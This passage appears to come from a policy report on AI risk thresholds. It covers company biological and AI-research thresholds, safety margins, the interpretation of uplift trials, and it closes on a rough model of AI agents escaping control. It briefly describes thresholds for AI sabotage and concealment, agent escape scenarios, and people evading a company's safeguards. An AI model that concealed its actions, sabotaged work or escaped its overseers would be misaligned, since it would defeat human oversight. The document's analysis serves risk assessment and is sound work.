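A model that reliably solves task 4 adds ten expected deaths, so task 4 is the capability threshold. A tester can check in an afternoon whether a model reliably solves it. The table also shows how strong the safeguards would need to be above the threshold. A model that solves task 5 adds 20 expected deaths, so its safeguards would have to prevent at least half of them.

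The threshold is only as reliable as the other numbers used to derive it. If the model's existence also doubled the number of attempts, solving task 2 would be enough to reach the limit. If the other hard stage had three routes instead of one, the threshold would be task 3. If the experts said that the chance for a model that solves task 3 could plausibly be as high as 0.35, a government that wanted to be safe even in that case would choose task 3, whatever the best guess was.

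#### How well the method has worked

Murray and colleagues have tested their method mainly on cyberattacks, where they can start from records of past incidents. In one check, they gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review after secretly falsifying three of them, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one person, and his ability to spot wrong numbers doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), used nine experts to estimate uplift in one scenario. It relied on language models for larger-scale estimates, which one expert checked for implausible values.

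More detailed risk models don't necessarily give better answers. Murray and colleagues find that narrow stages are easier to estimate and to match with a test, but that listing them forces the analyst to choose particular routes and leave others out. An expert who estimates the whole attack at once may allow for routes that nobody has written down.

Regulators do not yet have an agreed standard for risk modelling. Jackson and colleagues note that the code of practice under the EU's AI Act requires developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts have not agreed on what that means.

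The method also requires an indicator, for which Murray and colleagues want a test that researchers accept as a valid measure, that has tasks resembling the stage in question, and that the best models still score well below the maximum on. They mostly use benchmarks, because these are cheap and allow comparisons between models. They consider uplift studies more comprehensive, but each study covers one model and soon goes out of date.

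### What the published thresholds say

Companies wrote their thresholds in words and mostly left out the arithmetic. The Anthropic entries in this table paraphrase version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries paraphrase the 2025 wording that Anterola and colleagues reproduce.

| Company | Lower biological threshold | Higher biological threshold | Automated AI research |
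|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons that could be catastrophic | CB-2: a substitute for the rare specialists a well-funded team would need for a novel weapon | Models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for novices to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Critical: an expert could develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model could do the whole job without people | A generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
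| Google DeepMind | Uplift level 1: help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | None published | AI progress accelerates substantially from historical rates |

OpenAI's wording comes from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal obligations and said the framework remained the foundation of its approach. More generally, OpenAI says a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could open unprecedented new ones. In an April 2026 update to its earlier announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) added a further kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains.

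The lower biological thresholds are similar. All three companies are concerned with people of limited expertise or resources, and Anthropic and OpenAI both specify known weapons. But the companies attach no numbers to "significant", "meaningful" and "severe", so two testers with the same results could reasonably disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold. Murray and colleagues object to such words because a prediction of "significantly" more harm is very hard to prove wrong, whereas anyone can later check a prediction of ten times as much.

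Google DeepMind's threshold is the closest to a risk threshold, since it refers to expected harm. It is also the hardest to test directly, because a tester can't observe expected harm and would have to estimate it using all the steps above.

The baseline in a threshold matters as much as the adjectives. OpenAI's baseline is the tools of 2021, and the baseline for Anthropic's CB-2 is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents a gradual increase in risk from going unnoticed. Suppose each of five successive models makes an attacker 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the one before. Together they multiply the risk by 7.6, but a company that compared each new model only with what was already on the market would never see the risk double.

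#### Anthropic's trouble with its own wording

Anthropic has been unusually frank that its thresholds are hard to apply. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, as Anterola and colleagues report, it wrote of CB-1 that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold". At the time, CB-2 covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic wrote that, at face value, Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave such help. It rejected this literal reading because the reading did not match the risks the policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the text.

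Anthropic (2026) did so on 26 May. The new CB-2 threshold describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model crosses the threshold if, with its help, such a team could do work from start to finish that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. This is an improvement because it specifies the team, its budget and the comparison, but it still doesn't specify a test. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail, in advance, which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and instead asks developers to make a strong argument for safety.

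There is a reasonable case for that approach, because a test chosen a year in advance may be saturated by the time anyone needs it, and a company committed to it would then have to act on a meaningless score. But with that approach, an outsider can't independently determine whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and it thinks third parties should ultimately judge the arguments.

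#### Thresholds for loss of control

Expected harm is much harder to calculate for loss of control. Murray and colleagues point out that there is no baseline without AI to compare with and no attackers whose attempts anyone could count. Companies have instead set thresholds for conditions that would make loss of control more likely or more severe.

One is the automation of AI research. Anterola and colleagues show that the very different thresholds of OpenAI and Anthropic can both amount to gaining an extra year of progress. Under Anthropic's, progress runs at twice the normal rate for a year, so developers make two years' progress in one. Under OpenAI's, it runs at five times the normal rate for "several months", so they make 15 months' progress in three if "several" means three. The match also depends on using the same normal rate for both. It has since become less exact, because Anthropic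 now also requires progress to be double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. Anterola and colleagues turn the extra year of progress into a rule about growth in benchmark scores.

All three thresholds refer at least partly to acceleration that has already begun. By the time anyone confirms it, new models may be arriving faster than their overseers can respond. Anthropic's alternative condition, that its models could replace its research staff, might give earlier warning but relies more on judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research then in force, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

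Anthropic's other relevant threshold, for sabotage, covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and conceal what they are doing. Such a system crosses the threshold when it could plausibly carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. This depends partly on how people use the system, so the same model could cross the threshold when it helps an AI company train its successor but not when it runs a customer-service chatbot. Outsiders cannot tell from a public benchmark score whether a model has crossed the threshold, because they would also need to know what access the company has given it.

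#### A line in law and two lines in China

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, quantifies the severity of a catastrophic risk but not its probability. Anterola and colleagues summarise the law's definition as a risk of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A regulator who wanted a complete risk threshold would have to add a probability, such as one in 10,000 a year, and that number would determine how strict the rule was.

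The law's threshold is also far below the scale companies have in mind. Anthropic's CB-2 refers to events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model that could help kill several hundred people might therefore be well short of CB-2 and still pose a catastrophic risk under California law. Anthropic says it addresses statutory definitions in separate compliance documents, so anyone who reads that a model is below a company's threshold should check which definition the company used.

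The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in China in 2025, uses two lines. A red line marks an intolerable risk, and a yellow line is an early-warning indicator for that risk. A developer can deploy a model below the yellow line with routine monitoring. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and if a model passes the red line, the developer should halt development or deployment. The lines resemble the pair of limits in British nuclear regulation, but they are based on what a model can do or does rather than on a calculated probability of death. The yellow line's usefulness depends on its distance from the red line.

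### Why there is no usable biological floor

Anterola and colleagues tried to replace the companies' different wordings with common floors, meaning minimum thresholds that every company would share and outsiders could check. Any company could still set a stricter threshold. They followed Murray and colleagues' method and arrived at a working floor for cyberattacks but not for biology.

The cyber floor is based on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network. A model crosses the floor if it completes the whole attack in at least some runs, with a fixed computing budget. No model did this before 2026. Two models released in April 2026 have done it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten at first and six of ten in a later evaluation.

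To stop one lucky run from determining the result, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This precaution doesn't work, because with the type of interval they use, a single success puts the lower end above zero. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, if they required the lower end to be above 5 per cent, a model would need three successes in ten runs, and GPT-5.5 would have fallen short.

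They also say that the cyber floor would stay the same even if their estimates of harm changed. They justify it by the jump from no successes to some, and use the harm calculation only to help explain why the jump matters. That is probably wise, because their dollar figures depend on an estimate of worldwide cybercrime losses that runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and on many values they chose for illustration. But even in the domain with the best data, they did not derive the threshold from a level of harm.

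The data are much worse for biology than for cybersecurity. There have been effectively no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so nobody has observed how often they succeed or how much harm they do. Experts can estimate both, but they have no outcomes to check their estimates against, whereas a cybersecurity expert who is badly wrong about one stage can find out from incident reports.

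There is also no suitable test. Anterola and colleagues looked for one that models have not saturated, that researchers across companies have validated, and that covers every stage of an attack. Some written question sets no longer distinguish between models. A test of practical virology knowledge still does, but it covers only part of the process, and the best models already beat its expert baseline. Anthropic's uplift trials with experts cover the most of the process, but other groups can't replicate them. None of the tests directly measures the last part of an attack.

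Anterola and colleagues instead describe the floor they would set if the evidence existed. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer simulation would combine the estimates. The floor would apply if the chance of success rose by more than a preset factor, for example two, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results. The improvement would also have to be concentrated at the stages limited by physical access or hands-on skill. They argue that models already score at the top of the tests for some stages that depend on information, and that gains there would not change the overall chance of success.

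This condition conflicts with their formula. In the four-stage example, raising both of the easier stages to 0.9 more than triples the chance of success, and therefore the expected harm. The condition would exclude that increase, even though the added harm is equally bad whichever stage it comes from. A better reason for the condition is that written tests may exaggerate how much a model helps at the stages that depend on information. But experts could allow for that by lowering their estimates for those stages, which would make the condition unnecessary.

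The missing estimates can be obtained. Anterola and colleagues say that a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the problem in connection with the EU's AI Act. They also say that SaferAI, where Murray and colleagues developed their method, leads the consortium's risk modelling. Until that work produces estimates for each stage, a statement that a model has crossed a biological threshold is a judgement by the company or evaluator making it, and a policymaker should ask for the reasoning as well as the score.

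### How early a trigger has to be

Safeguards take time to build, so a trigger set exactly at the dangerous level is too late. The safety margin, the distance between the level that sets off action and the level judged dangerous, has to be at least

growth rate × response time.

If an index of AI capability rises by 15 points a year and the response takes six months, the trigger must be 7.5 points below the dangerous level. This calculation requires knowing the dangerous level, which nobody has worked out for biology.

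The growth rate should be the fastest plausible one, because the average can be much too low. Anterola and colleagues report that, on Anthropic's own version of such an index, the company's best models improved by about 16 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Between Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the score rose by 16 points in 134 days, or about 44 points a year. At that rate, a six-month response needs a margin of 22 points. If automating research made progress five times as fast as the original 15 points a year, the margin would have to be 37.5 points.

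Models also improve in jumps. Claude Mythos Preview scored nine points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, which preceded it by two months. With a margin of 7.5 points, one model could therefore score below the trigger and the next above the dangerous level. Testing models during training, not just afterwards, would help catch such a jump.

The margin must also cover the time between tests. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. If a company tests every six months, a model can cross the trigger the day after a test and go unnoticed until the next one. At the original growth rate, a six-month detection delay followed by a six-month response requires a margin of 15 points.

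A wide margin can put safeguards in place too early. If a regulator sets the trigger 22 points early and growth turns out to be 15 points a year, a six-month response will be complete nearly a year before anyone needs it. That is acceptable for a cheap safeguard such as better monitoring, but it is a long time to delay a useful product.

Companies have found margins hard to measure. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy called for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. The company later admitted that its evaluations in one domain weren't designed to establish this buffer, because it could not predict the buffer with confidence using its techniques, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Google DeepMind says it applies safeguards before models reach its critical levels. This is the right principle, but whether the safeguards are ready in time depends on the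 size of the margin.

A company's restrictions keep a dangerous ability from attackers only until someone releases an equally capable open-weight model, a lag that the AI Security Institute put at four or eight months. Any protection needed after that, such as tighter controls on DNA synthesis, must be ready by the time the open model is released.

If such a defence takes 18 months to build and the lag is four months, work has to begin 14 months before the best closed model reaches the dangerous level. At 15 points a year, the trigger then has to be 17.5 points below that level, or 12.5 points below it if the lag is eight months. The company's own safeguards take six months in this example, so they still need a trigger only 7.5 points below it. A government that waited for the company's trigger before building its defences would therefore start five to ten points too late.

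## Reading the evidence on biological risk

Nobody has yet derived a biological threshold from a level of harm, but evaluators keep publishing biological results, and officials have to decide what each one justifies. The weakest evidence comes from models answering questions on their own. Trials in which people use a model to write a laboratory plan are stronger evidence, and trials in which people use one while doing laboratory work are stronger still. These trials also take longer and cost more, so there are many results from models answering questions and very few from laboratories.

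Even laboratory trials use stand-ins for the dangerous work. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that biological weapons are often too dangerous to test directly, and that key evidence about attackers and their technical bottlenecks is confidential.

### Questions and troubleshooting

On the AI Security Institute's main set of biology questions, people with PhDs or similar experience scored 38 per cent. In relative terms, models from 2022 scored about 40 per cent lower than these experts, and by 2025 the best models scored about 60 per cent higher. That is about 61 per cent of the marks, so the questions can still be used to measure some improvement.

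Scores have less room to rise on the institute's troubleshooting questions, which ask what has gone wrong in an experiment. Experts scored 44 per cent and the best models about 83 per cent. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model the institute tested did. In mid-2025, models also began to beat experts on questions with images, which imitate how a beginner might ask for help at the bench.

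Other groups have found similar results. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical questions with images. In its hardest version, a model must pick every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Experts average 22.1 per cent, and Anthropic reported 47.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three tasks that need both biology and software skills, and every agent beat the median expert on all three. The paper also reports physical tests of some of this work. In three experiments, instructions that an OpenAI model had written for a laboratory robot gave the expected result.

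SecureBio combines several tests into a single score, the Bio Capabilities Index. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes a clear rise in the index across successive generations of models. A combined score is less sensitive to the quirks of any one test, but these tests all run on a computer. If they exaggerate how much a model can help someone in a laboratory, combining them won't correct this.

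There is some reason to think benchmark scores exaggerate how much a model would help a novice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that experts write the questions, in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not recognise a wrong answer, and so may be unable to draw on the expert knowledge of a model that beats experts on such a test.

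*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced another set of knowledge questions, defends such tests against the objection that equipment and materials are the real obstacle. Automation and outsourcing may reduce that obstacle, and some knowledge helps people get around it. Knowledge of more dangerous threats could also increase the harm from successful attacks. These are good reasons to keep testing knowledge, but they concern what might happen outside the test, so they support a follow-up study with human participants better than they support restricting the model.

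### How a test stops warning

A test can stop being useful in two ways. One is saturation, when scores get so close to the maximum that better models can't score noticeably higher. The other happens sooner, when every new model passes the threshold.

In the earlier hypothetical example, a positive result raised the probability that a model was dangerous from 2 to about 16 per cent. If ordinary models improve until they all pass the threshold and are flagged, the probability that a flagged model is dangerous falls back to 2 per cent, and a regulator learns nothing from a positive result.

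Anthropic treats a score below 50 per cent on its long virology tasks as evidence that a model has not reached the company's lower biological threshold, and a score above 80 per cent as evidence that it has. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 89 and 88 per cent on two of these tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 84.5 and 91.2 per cent. All four scores are above 80 per cent, so they can't show whether Opus 4.5, the newer model, is more dangerous.

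Tests that models still fail are more informative, because a failure can rule a danger out. Anthropic set a cutoff score for each of six computational biology tests, and considered a model that scored below it clearly short of the company's higher threshold. Opus 4.5 exceeded the cutoff on three tests. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its successor, Opus 4.6, had exceeded it on all six. The company could no longer use those tests to argue that Opus 4.6 was safe, although the results did not prove that it was dangerous.

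For some tests, nobody knows where to set the threshold. On a set of questions about unusual biological engineering, biologists with PhDs scored 14 per cent on a sample of the questions, Opus 4.5 scored 52 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60 per cent. Anthropic thinks a model that scores badly on these questions could not help with creative weapons development, but it doesn't know what a high score means. It also warns that a model can cross an important threshold unnoticed when scores rise only slightly from one model to the next.

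### Written plans

The AI Security Institute's uplift trial, in which non-experts wrote a laboratory protocol, produced an odds ratio of 4.7, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. It is easy to read this as "4.7 times as likely to succeed", which is wrong. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure,

odds = p / (1 − p),

and the model multiplied these odds by 4.7.

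Suppose 20 per cent of the internet group had written a feasible protocol. Their odds would be 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.7 gives 1.175, which corresponds to a success rate of 1.175/2.175, or about 54 per cent. People with the model would then be 2.7 times as likely to succeed. This multiple would be different if the internet group had a different success rate, even with the same odds ratio.

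| Success rate with the internet only | Success rate with the model | Times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 60% | 88% | 1.5 |

The Trends Report gives the odds ratio without the two success rates, so a reader can't tell which row applies. The row matters because expected harm rises in proportion to the chance that an attempt succeeds. The 4.5 in the top row would raise expected harm by 350 per cent, while the 1.5 in the bottom row would raise it by only 50 per cent. Anyone given an odds ratio should ask for both success rates.

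The effect is unlikely to be due to chance. The interval runs from 41 to 66 per cent, against a base of 20 per cent, so even the low end would double the success rate. The marking is not arbitrary either, because the institute's graders score protocols out of ten and a score below five means that something essential is missing. The institute's staff also tested selected protocols in a laboratory to check that the scores were meaningful.

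A second study, *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks*, supports the same conclusion. It compared novices with and without models on eight sets of computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that novices with a model were 4.16 times more accurate. They achieved this despite the models' safeguards, and in some cases they beat experts.

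These trials show that people with little training can now produce better plans, but they don't show that those people could carry the plans out. A participant can also hand in more or less what the model wrote, and then the trial mostly measures how well the model writes. Participants contribute more in a laboratory because the model can't do the lab work for them.

#### Anthropic's trials with experts

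Anthropic has run a series of planning trials in which PhD-level experts wrote a detailed plan for a difficult virology task with or without a model. These trials are relevant to the company's higher biological threshold, which concerns help for people who are already skilled. Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic specified two results that it would treat as an important signal: an average score more than twice that of the internet-only group, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18.

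| Model | Average score | Ratio to that trial's internet-only group | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97 | 5.8 |

Anthropic published no confidence intervals for these ratios, which appear to rise steadily toward the threshold of 2. The ratio of 1.97 implies that the internet-only group averaged about 0.339. If that group had averaged 0.333, the ratio would have passed 2. One or two weaker participants in the group could easily have lowered its average that much.

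The missing interval could be wide. If each group had ten people and the scores within each group had a standard deviation of 0.15 (both figures are invented), the standard error of each average would be 0.15/√10, or about 0.047. The 95 per cent interval around 1.97 would then run from roughly 1.4 to 2.7, so we could not tell whether the true value was above or below 2.

The next trial reversed the trend. Experts using Opus 4.6 averaged 0.52 and made 6.6 critical failures, compared with 0.61 and 5.6 for those using Opus 4.5. A real decline in helpfulness would be surprising, since Opus 4.6 had just passed all six computational tests. Anthropic suggests that the conditions may explain some of the difference, because the Opus 4.6 groups had three days and the Opus 4.5 groups had four. The published score for Opus 4.5 also changed, from 0.668 in its own system card to 0.61 in the next one, a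 drop nearly two-thirds as large as the gap between the two models.

In the second system card, Anthropic also lowered the threshold for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8. A model must make fewer critical failures to meet the lower threshold, so the change made this indicator less sensitive. One argument for the change is that a single critical failure would probably make a plan unworkable, as Anthropic had explained earlier. The change didn't affect the outcome, because 6.6 failures is too many under either threshold. But a regulator who relies on such a threshold should have a say in changing it.

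Few companies had published anything comparable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial, an earlier study with groups of eight to ten people. In November 2026, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a small trial in which novices wrote plans that the company marked against 14 criteria. Reflection used a different baseline. It compared its new model, Beam, with an existing model, Kimi K3, and did not find a statistically significant difference. A null result in this comparison would mean at most that Beam adds little to what Kimi K3 already offers, not that either model is safe.

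### Novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran the largest physical trial so far. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, and Sentinel Bio. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modelled a workflow with both legitimate and dangerous uses. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers were switched off, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the outcome. The staff judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

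The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) did so. The difference is far too small to be statistically significant. Someone who wanted reassurance could cite this result as evidence from the best available study that AI does not help.

#### What the trial could have detected

That reading is a mistake because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial would have failed to detect most of the effects that matter.

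With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed at least 13 successes, or 17 per cent, to reach significance on the trial's one-sided test. Chance variation affects both groups, so a true success rate of 17 per cent would often have produced fewer than 13 successes. The true rate with AI would have had to be about 22 per cent, more than three times the rate without it, for the trial to have a better than 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues' estimates are a little more favourable. They give a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the success rate to about 17 per cent, but only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling, which would raise it to about 12 per cent.

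If the models had nearly doubled the number of novices who succeeded, this trial would probably have missed it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an exact doubling from 6.6 per cent, a trial would need roughly 280 people in each group. A trial with easier tasks would need fewer people. If a fifth of people succeeded without AI, about 75 in each group would give the same chance of detecting a doubling, which is almost exactly the size of the groups in this trial.

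The 95 per cent confidence interval for the trial's main result runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.62 times that rate, so a huge effect is unlikely, at least for these models and these participants.

#### Partial progress

Hong and colleagues also measured how far participants got, which let them use data from the many who never finished. People with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. On one basic skill, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance.

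The researchers then fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks as a sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The probability that AI helps at all was about 86 per cent for the typical task and 78 per cent for the sequence. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Its estimates are still the best available, and they are more useful to a policymaker than the statement that the difference was not significant.

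Hong and colleagues' trial produced a null result, but its data come close to triggering a precautionary rule. If they had the evidence, Anterola and colleagues would set a floor that applies when the 90th percentile of the estimated increase exceeds some factor, for example two. If the uncertainty in Hong and colleagues' estimates has the usual skewed shape for a ratio, the 90th percentile is about 2.1 for a typical task, just above that threshold, and 1.9 for the core sequence, just below it. The comparison is loose because the trial covered only part of what an attacker would have to do.

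The evidence is also old. The trial began in June 2025, and its results appeared about eight months later, in February 2026. Open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, so they may have matched the models in the trial by the time the results appeared. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. No published laboratory trial appears to have used a model released in 2026, though Reflection says it has begun some.

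### Whether hands-on skill is still a barrier

People disagree most about how hard it is to turn a good plan into a working result. Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, skills that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, a model that writes excellent plans adds little danger.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) argues for scepticism about biological risk from AI. Its co-authors include Casper and Bommasani, who disagree about how early to regulate. The paper reviews four early studies of whether models help people plan biological attacks. One suggested that models would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. The RAND study, with 45 participants, and the OpenAI study, with 100, found no statistically significant benefit from using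 a model compared with using the internet alone. Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" for Claude 3 but did not fully report its methods.

Peppin and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on those trials. Information is usually needed early in a long chain of steps, and an attacker must also get materials and equipment, do the laboratory work and release the result. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. They found no study that connected better information to success at the later stages, and concluded that current models posed no immediate risk. They recommend studying the whole chain, and paying more attention to AI tools built specifically for biology than to general-purpose models as a whole.

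The argument about the chain is sound, because help with the easier stages raises the overall chance of success only so far. The expected-harm formula reflects this. The argument from the trials is weaker. Peppin and colleagues conclude from "no significant uplift" that models don't meaningfully increase the risk, but trials of that size could easily miss a moderate effect. The trials also tested models from 2024 or earlier, and later planning studies found large effects with newer models.

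Roger Brent and T. Greg McKelvey take the opposite view in their 2025 paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*. Several findings support this view. Anthropic reports that the experts it surveyed generally consider tacit knowledge important, but some think people overstate it as a barrier. Hong and colleagues had expected one of their tasks to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but 55 per cent of the internet group managed it without AI. Five people in that group completed the core sequence in eight weeks with no teacher. They had a fully equipped laboratory and simplified tasks, so an attacker would face more obstacles, but skills that a beginner can learn in eight weeks are not much of a barrier. Liu and colleagues' experiments with a laboratory robot also suggest that some of the skills may become unnecessary.

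Other results from the same trial support the sceptics. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn the work better by watching it than by reading about it. Participants with AI found it less helpful as the weeks passed, while those without it increasingly believed that it would have helped them. On the most technical task, the models often gave wrong answers that the novices could not correct.

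The evidence conflicts on whether practice with AI would help. In the AI Security Institute's unpublished laboratory studies, novices who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship for the one task they could analyse. Neither finding shows whether practice helps, because people choose how much to use a model. Heavier use might reflect persistence, which also makes success more likely, or difficulty with the task, which makes failure more likely.

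Most of this dispute concerns novices, who may not be the people to worry about most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with some university training may gain more from a model, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Half of the participants in Hong and colleagues' trial came from biological fields, but the researchers excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. The pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recruited employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done such work. Regulators would probably learn more from a trial with people who already have laboratory skills than from another trial with novices. It would also need fewer participants, because more of them would succeed without AI.

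A little evidence comes from real use. In September 2026, Volz reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic had banned accounts belonging to scientists who had evaded its controls and disguised the purpose of their research. At least one project appeared to be for a military research institute. Anthropic could not tell whether the work was legitimate, since the same research can lead to vaccines or weapons, and blocked it because missing a real threat could do so much harm. These cases suggest that trained people will try to get around restrictions, but they can't show how many people want to build weapons or whether the model would have made a difference to them.

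### Refusals and open weights

A model that refuses dangerous questions scores badly on a test that consists of such questions. SecureBio says this is why some newer models score lower on its index than older ones from the same company. A regulator who saw only the index could mistake a better safeguard for a weaker model. Ability and refusals therefore need separate tests. The test of ability needs a model with its safeguards removed, as in Anthropic's own biological trials, and the test of refusals needs the public version.

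According to SecureBio, *BioTIER* (2026) tests whether a model still refuses a dangerous request after someone has disguised it, and whether it still answers harmless biology questions. The second check matters because a model that refused all biology questions would pass the first but be useless to medical researchers. A refusal rate is weak evidence of how much an answer would have helped. The AI Security Institute notes that even when a model complies with a harmful request, its answer may be wrong or too technical for a novice to use.

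Refusals offer little protection in open-weight models, because users can easily remove them and switch off any separate monitoring system. The right figure to use for such a model is therefore its ability measured without safeguards. The institute sees some early promise in leaving dangerous material out of the training data, but it isn't yet clear how well this works.

### Which results support which measures

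The five levels of response need different amounts of evidence because mistakes at some levels are more serious than at others. The right-hand column gives the position at the end of 2026.

| Measure | Biological result that would support it | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| More measurement | A model beats experts on knowledge or troubleshooting questions | Yes, repeatedly |
| Disclosure and audit | Models pass the scores that developers had used to rule danger out | Yes |
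| Required safeguards and access limits | A controlled trial shows better written plans, with an interval well clear of no effect | Yes, for non-experts |
| Limits on release | A laboratory trial shows higher success, with most of the interval above a factor agreed beforehand | No |
| A halt to training | Strong laboratory results, plus evidence that limits on release would not contain the danger | No |

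The middle row is the most debatable, because a planning trial does not test the laboratory stage and a sceptic could reasonably ask for more evidence. But filters on dangerous requests are fairly cheap and easy to relax, and planning trials with large effects already make it plausible that models help. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI similarly considered Anthropic's decision to add safeguards as a precaution largely justified, though it did not think the tests were strong evidence that amateurs could build weapons. The case is stronger for narrow filters than for broad ones, which would burden many more legitimate researchers.

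Any permanent ban on publishing a model's weights should wait for a laboratory result. Delaying publication for a few months while someone runs a laboratory trial requires less evidence, because a delay is reversible. Strong planning results could justify the delay, provided the trial has a fixed end date and enough participants to detect the effect that matters.

Evidence of biological risk is unlikely on its own to justify a halt to training. Misuse requires access to the model, so keeping it from the public prevents most of the harm that a halt would. A halt would add protection mainly if someone could steal the model or the developer's staff might misuse it, and an uplift trial can't measure either risk.

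The same standard should apply to relaxing a safeguard. A null result justifies doing so only if the trial used a current model, included people with some laboratory experience, and produced an interval entirely below the agreed factor. If that factor were two, Hong and colleagues' trial would not qualify, because its interval extends to 2.62.

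## Reading the evidence on loss of control

A person who misuses a model to cause biological harm supplies the intent and arranges the access. In a loss of control nobody does either, so the evidence has to cover three things. These are the ability of an AI agent (a model that works through long tasks on its own, using tools) to escape human control, its inclination to try, and the opportunity that its surroundings give it. Multiplying them gives a rough count:

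escapes per year = runs with an opening × chance that the agent tries × chance that it succeeds.

Suppose a company's AI agents carry out a million runs a year, and one run in 100 gives the agent an opportunity to escape. If agents try to escape in one of every 1,000 such runs, and one attempt in ten succeeds, the company can expect one escape a year. It would expect none if the agents never tried, however capable they were, or if they never had an opportunity. A regulator who knows only how often agents have opportunities, how often they try, or how often they succeed therefore knows very little about how many escapes to expect.

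The factors also tend to rise together. A more capable agent finds openings that a weaker one would miss, and companies give more access to agents that do good work.

### Ability to replicate and to do research

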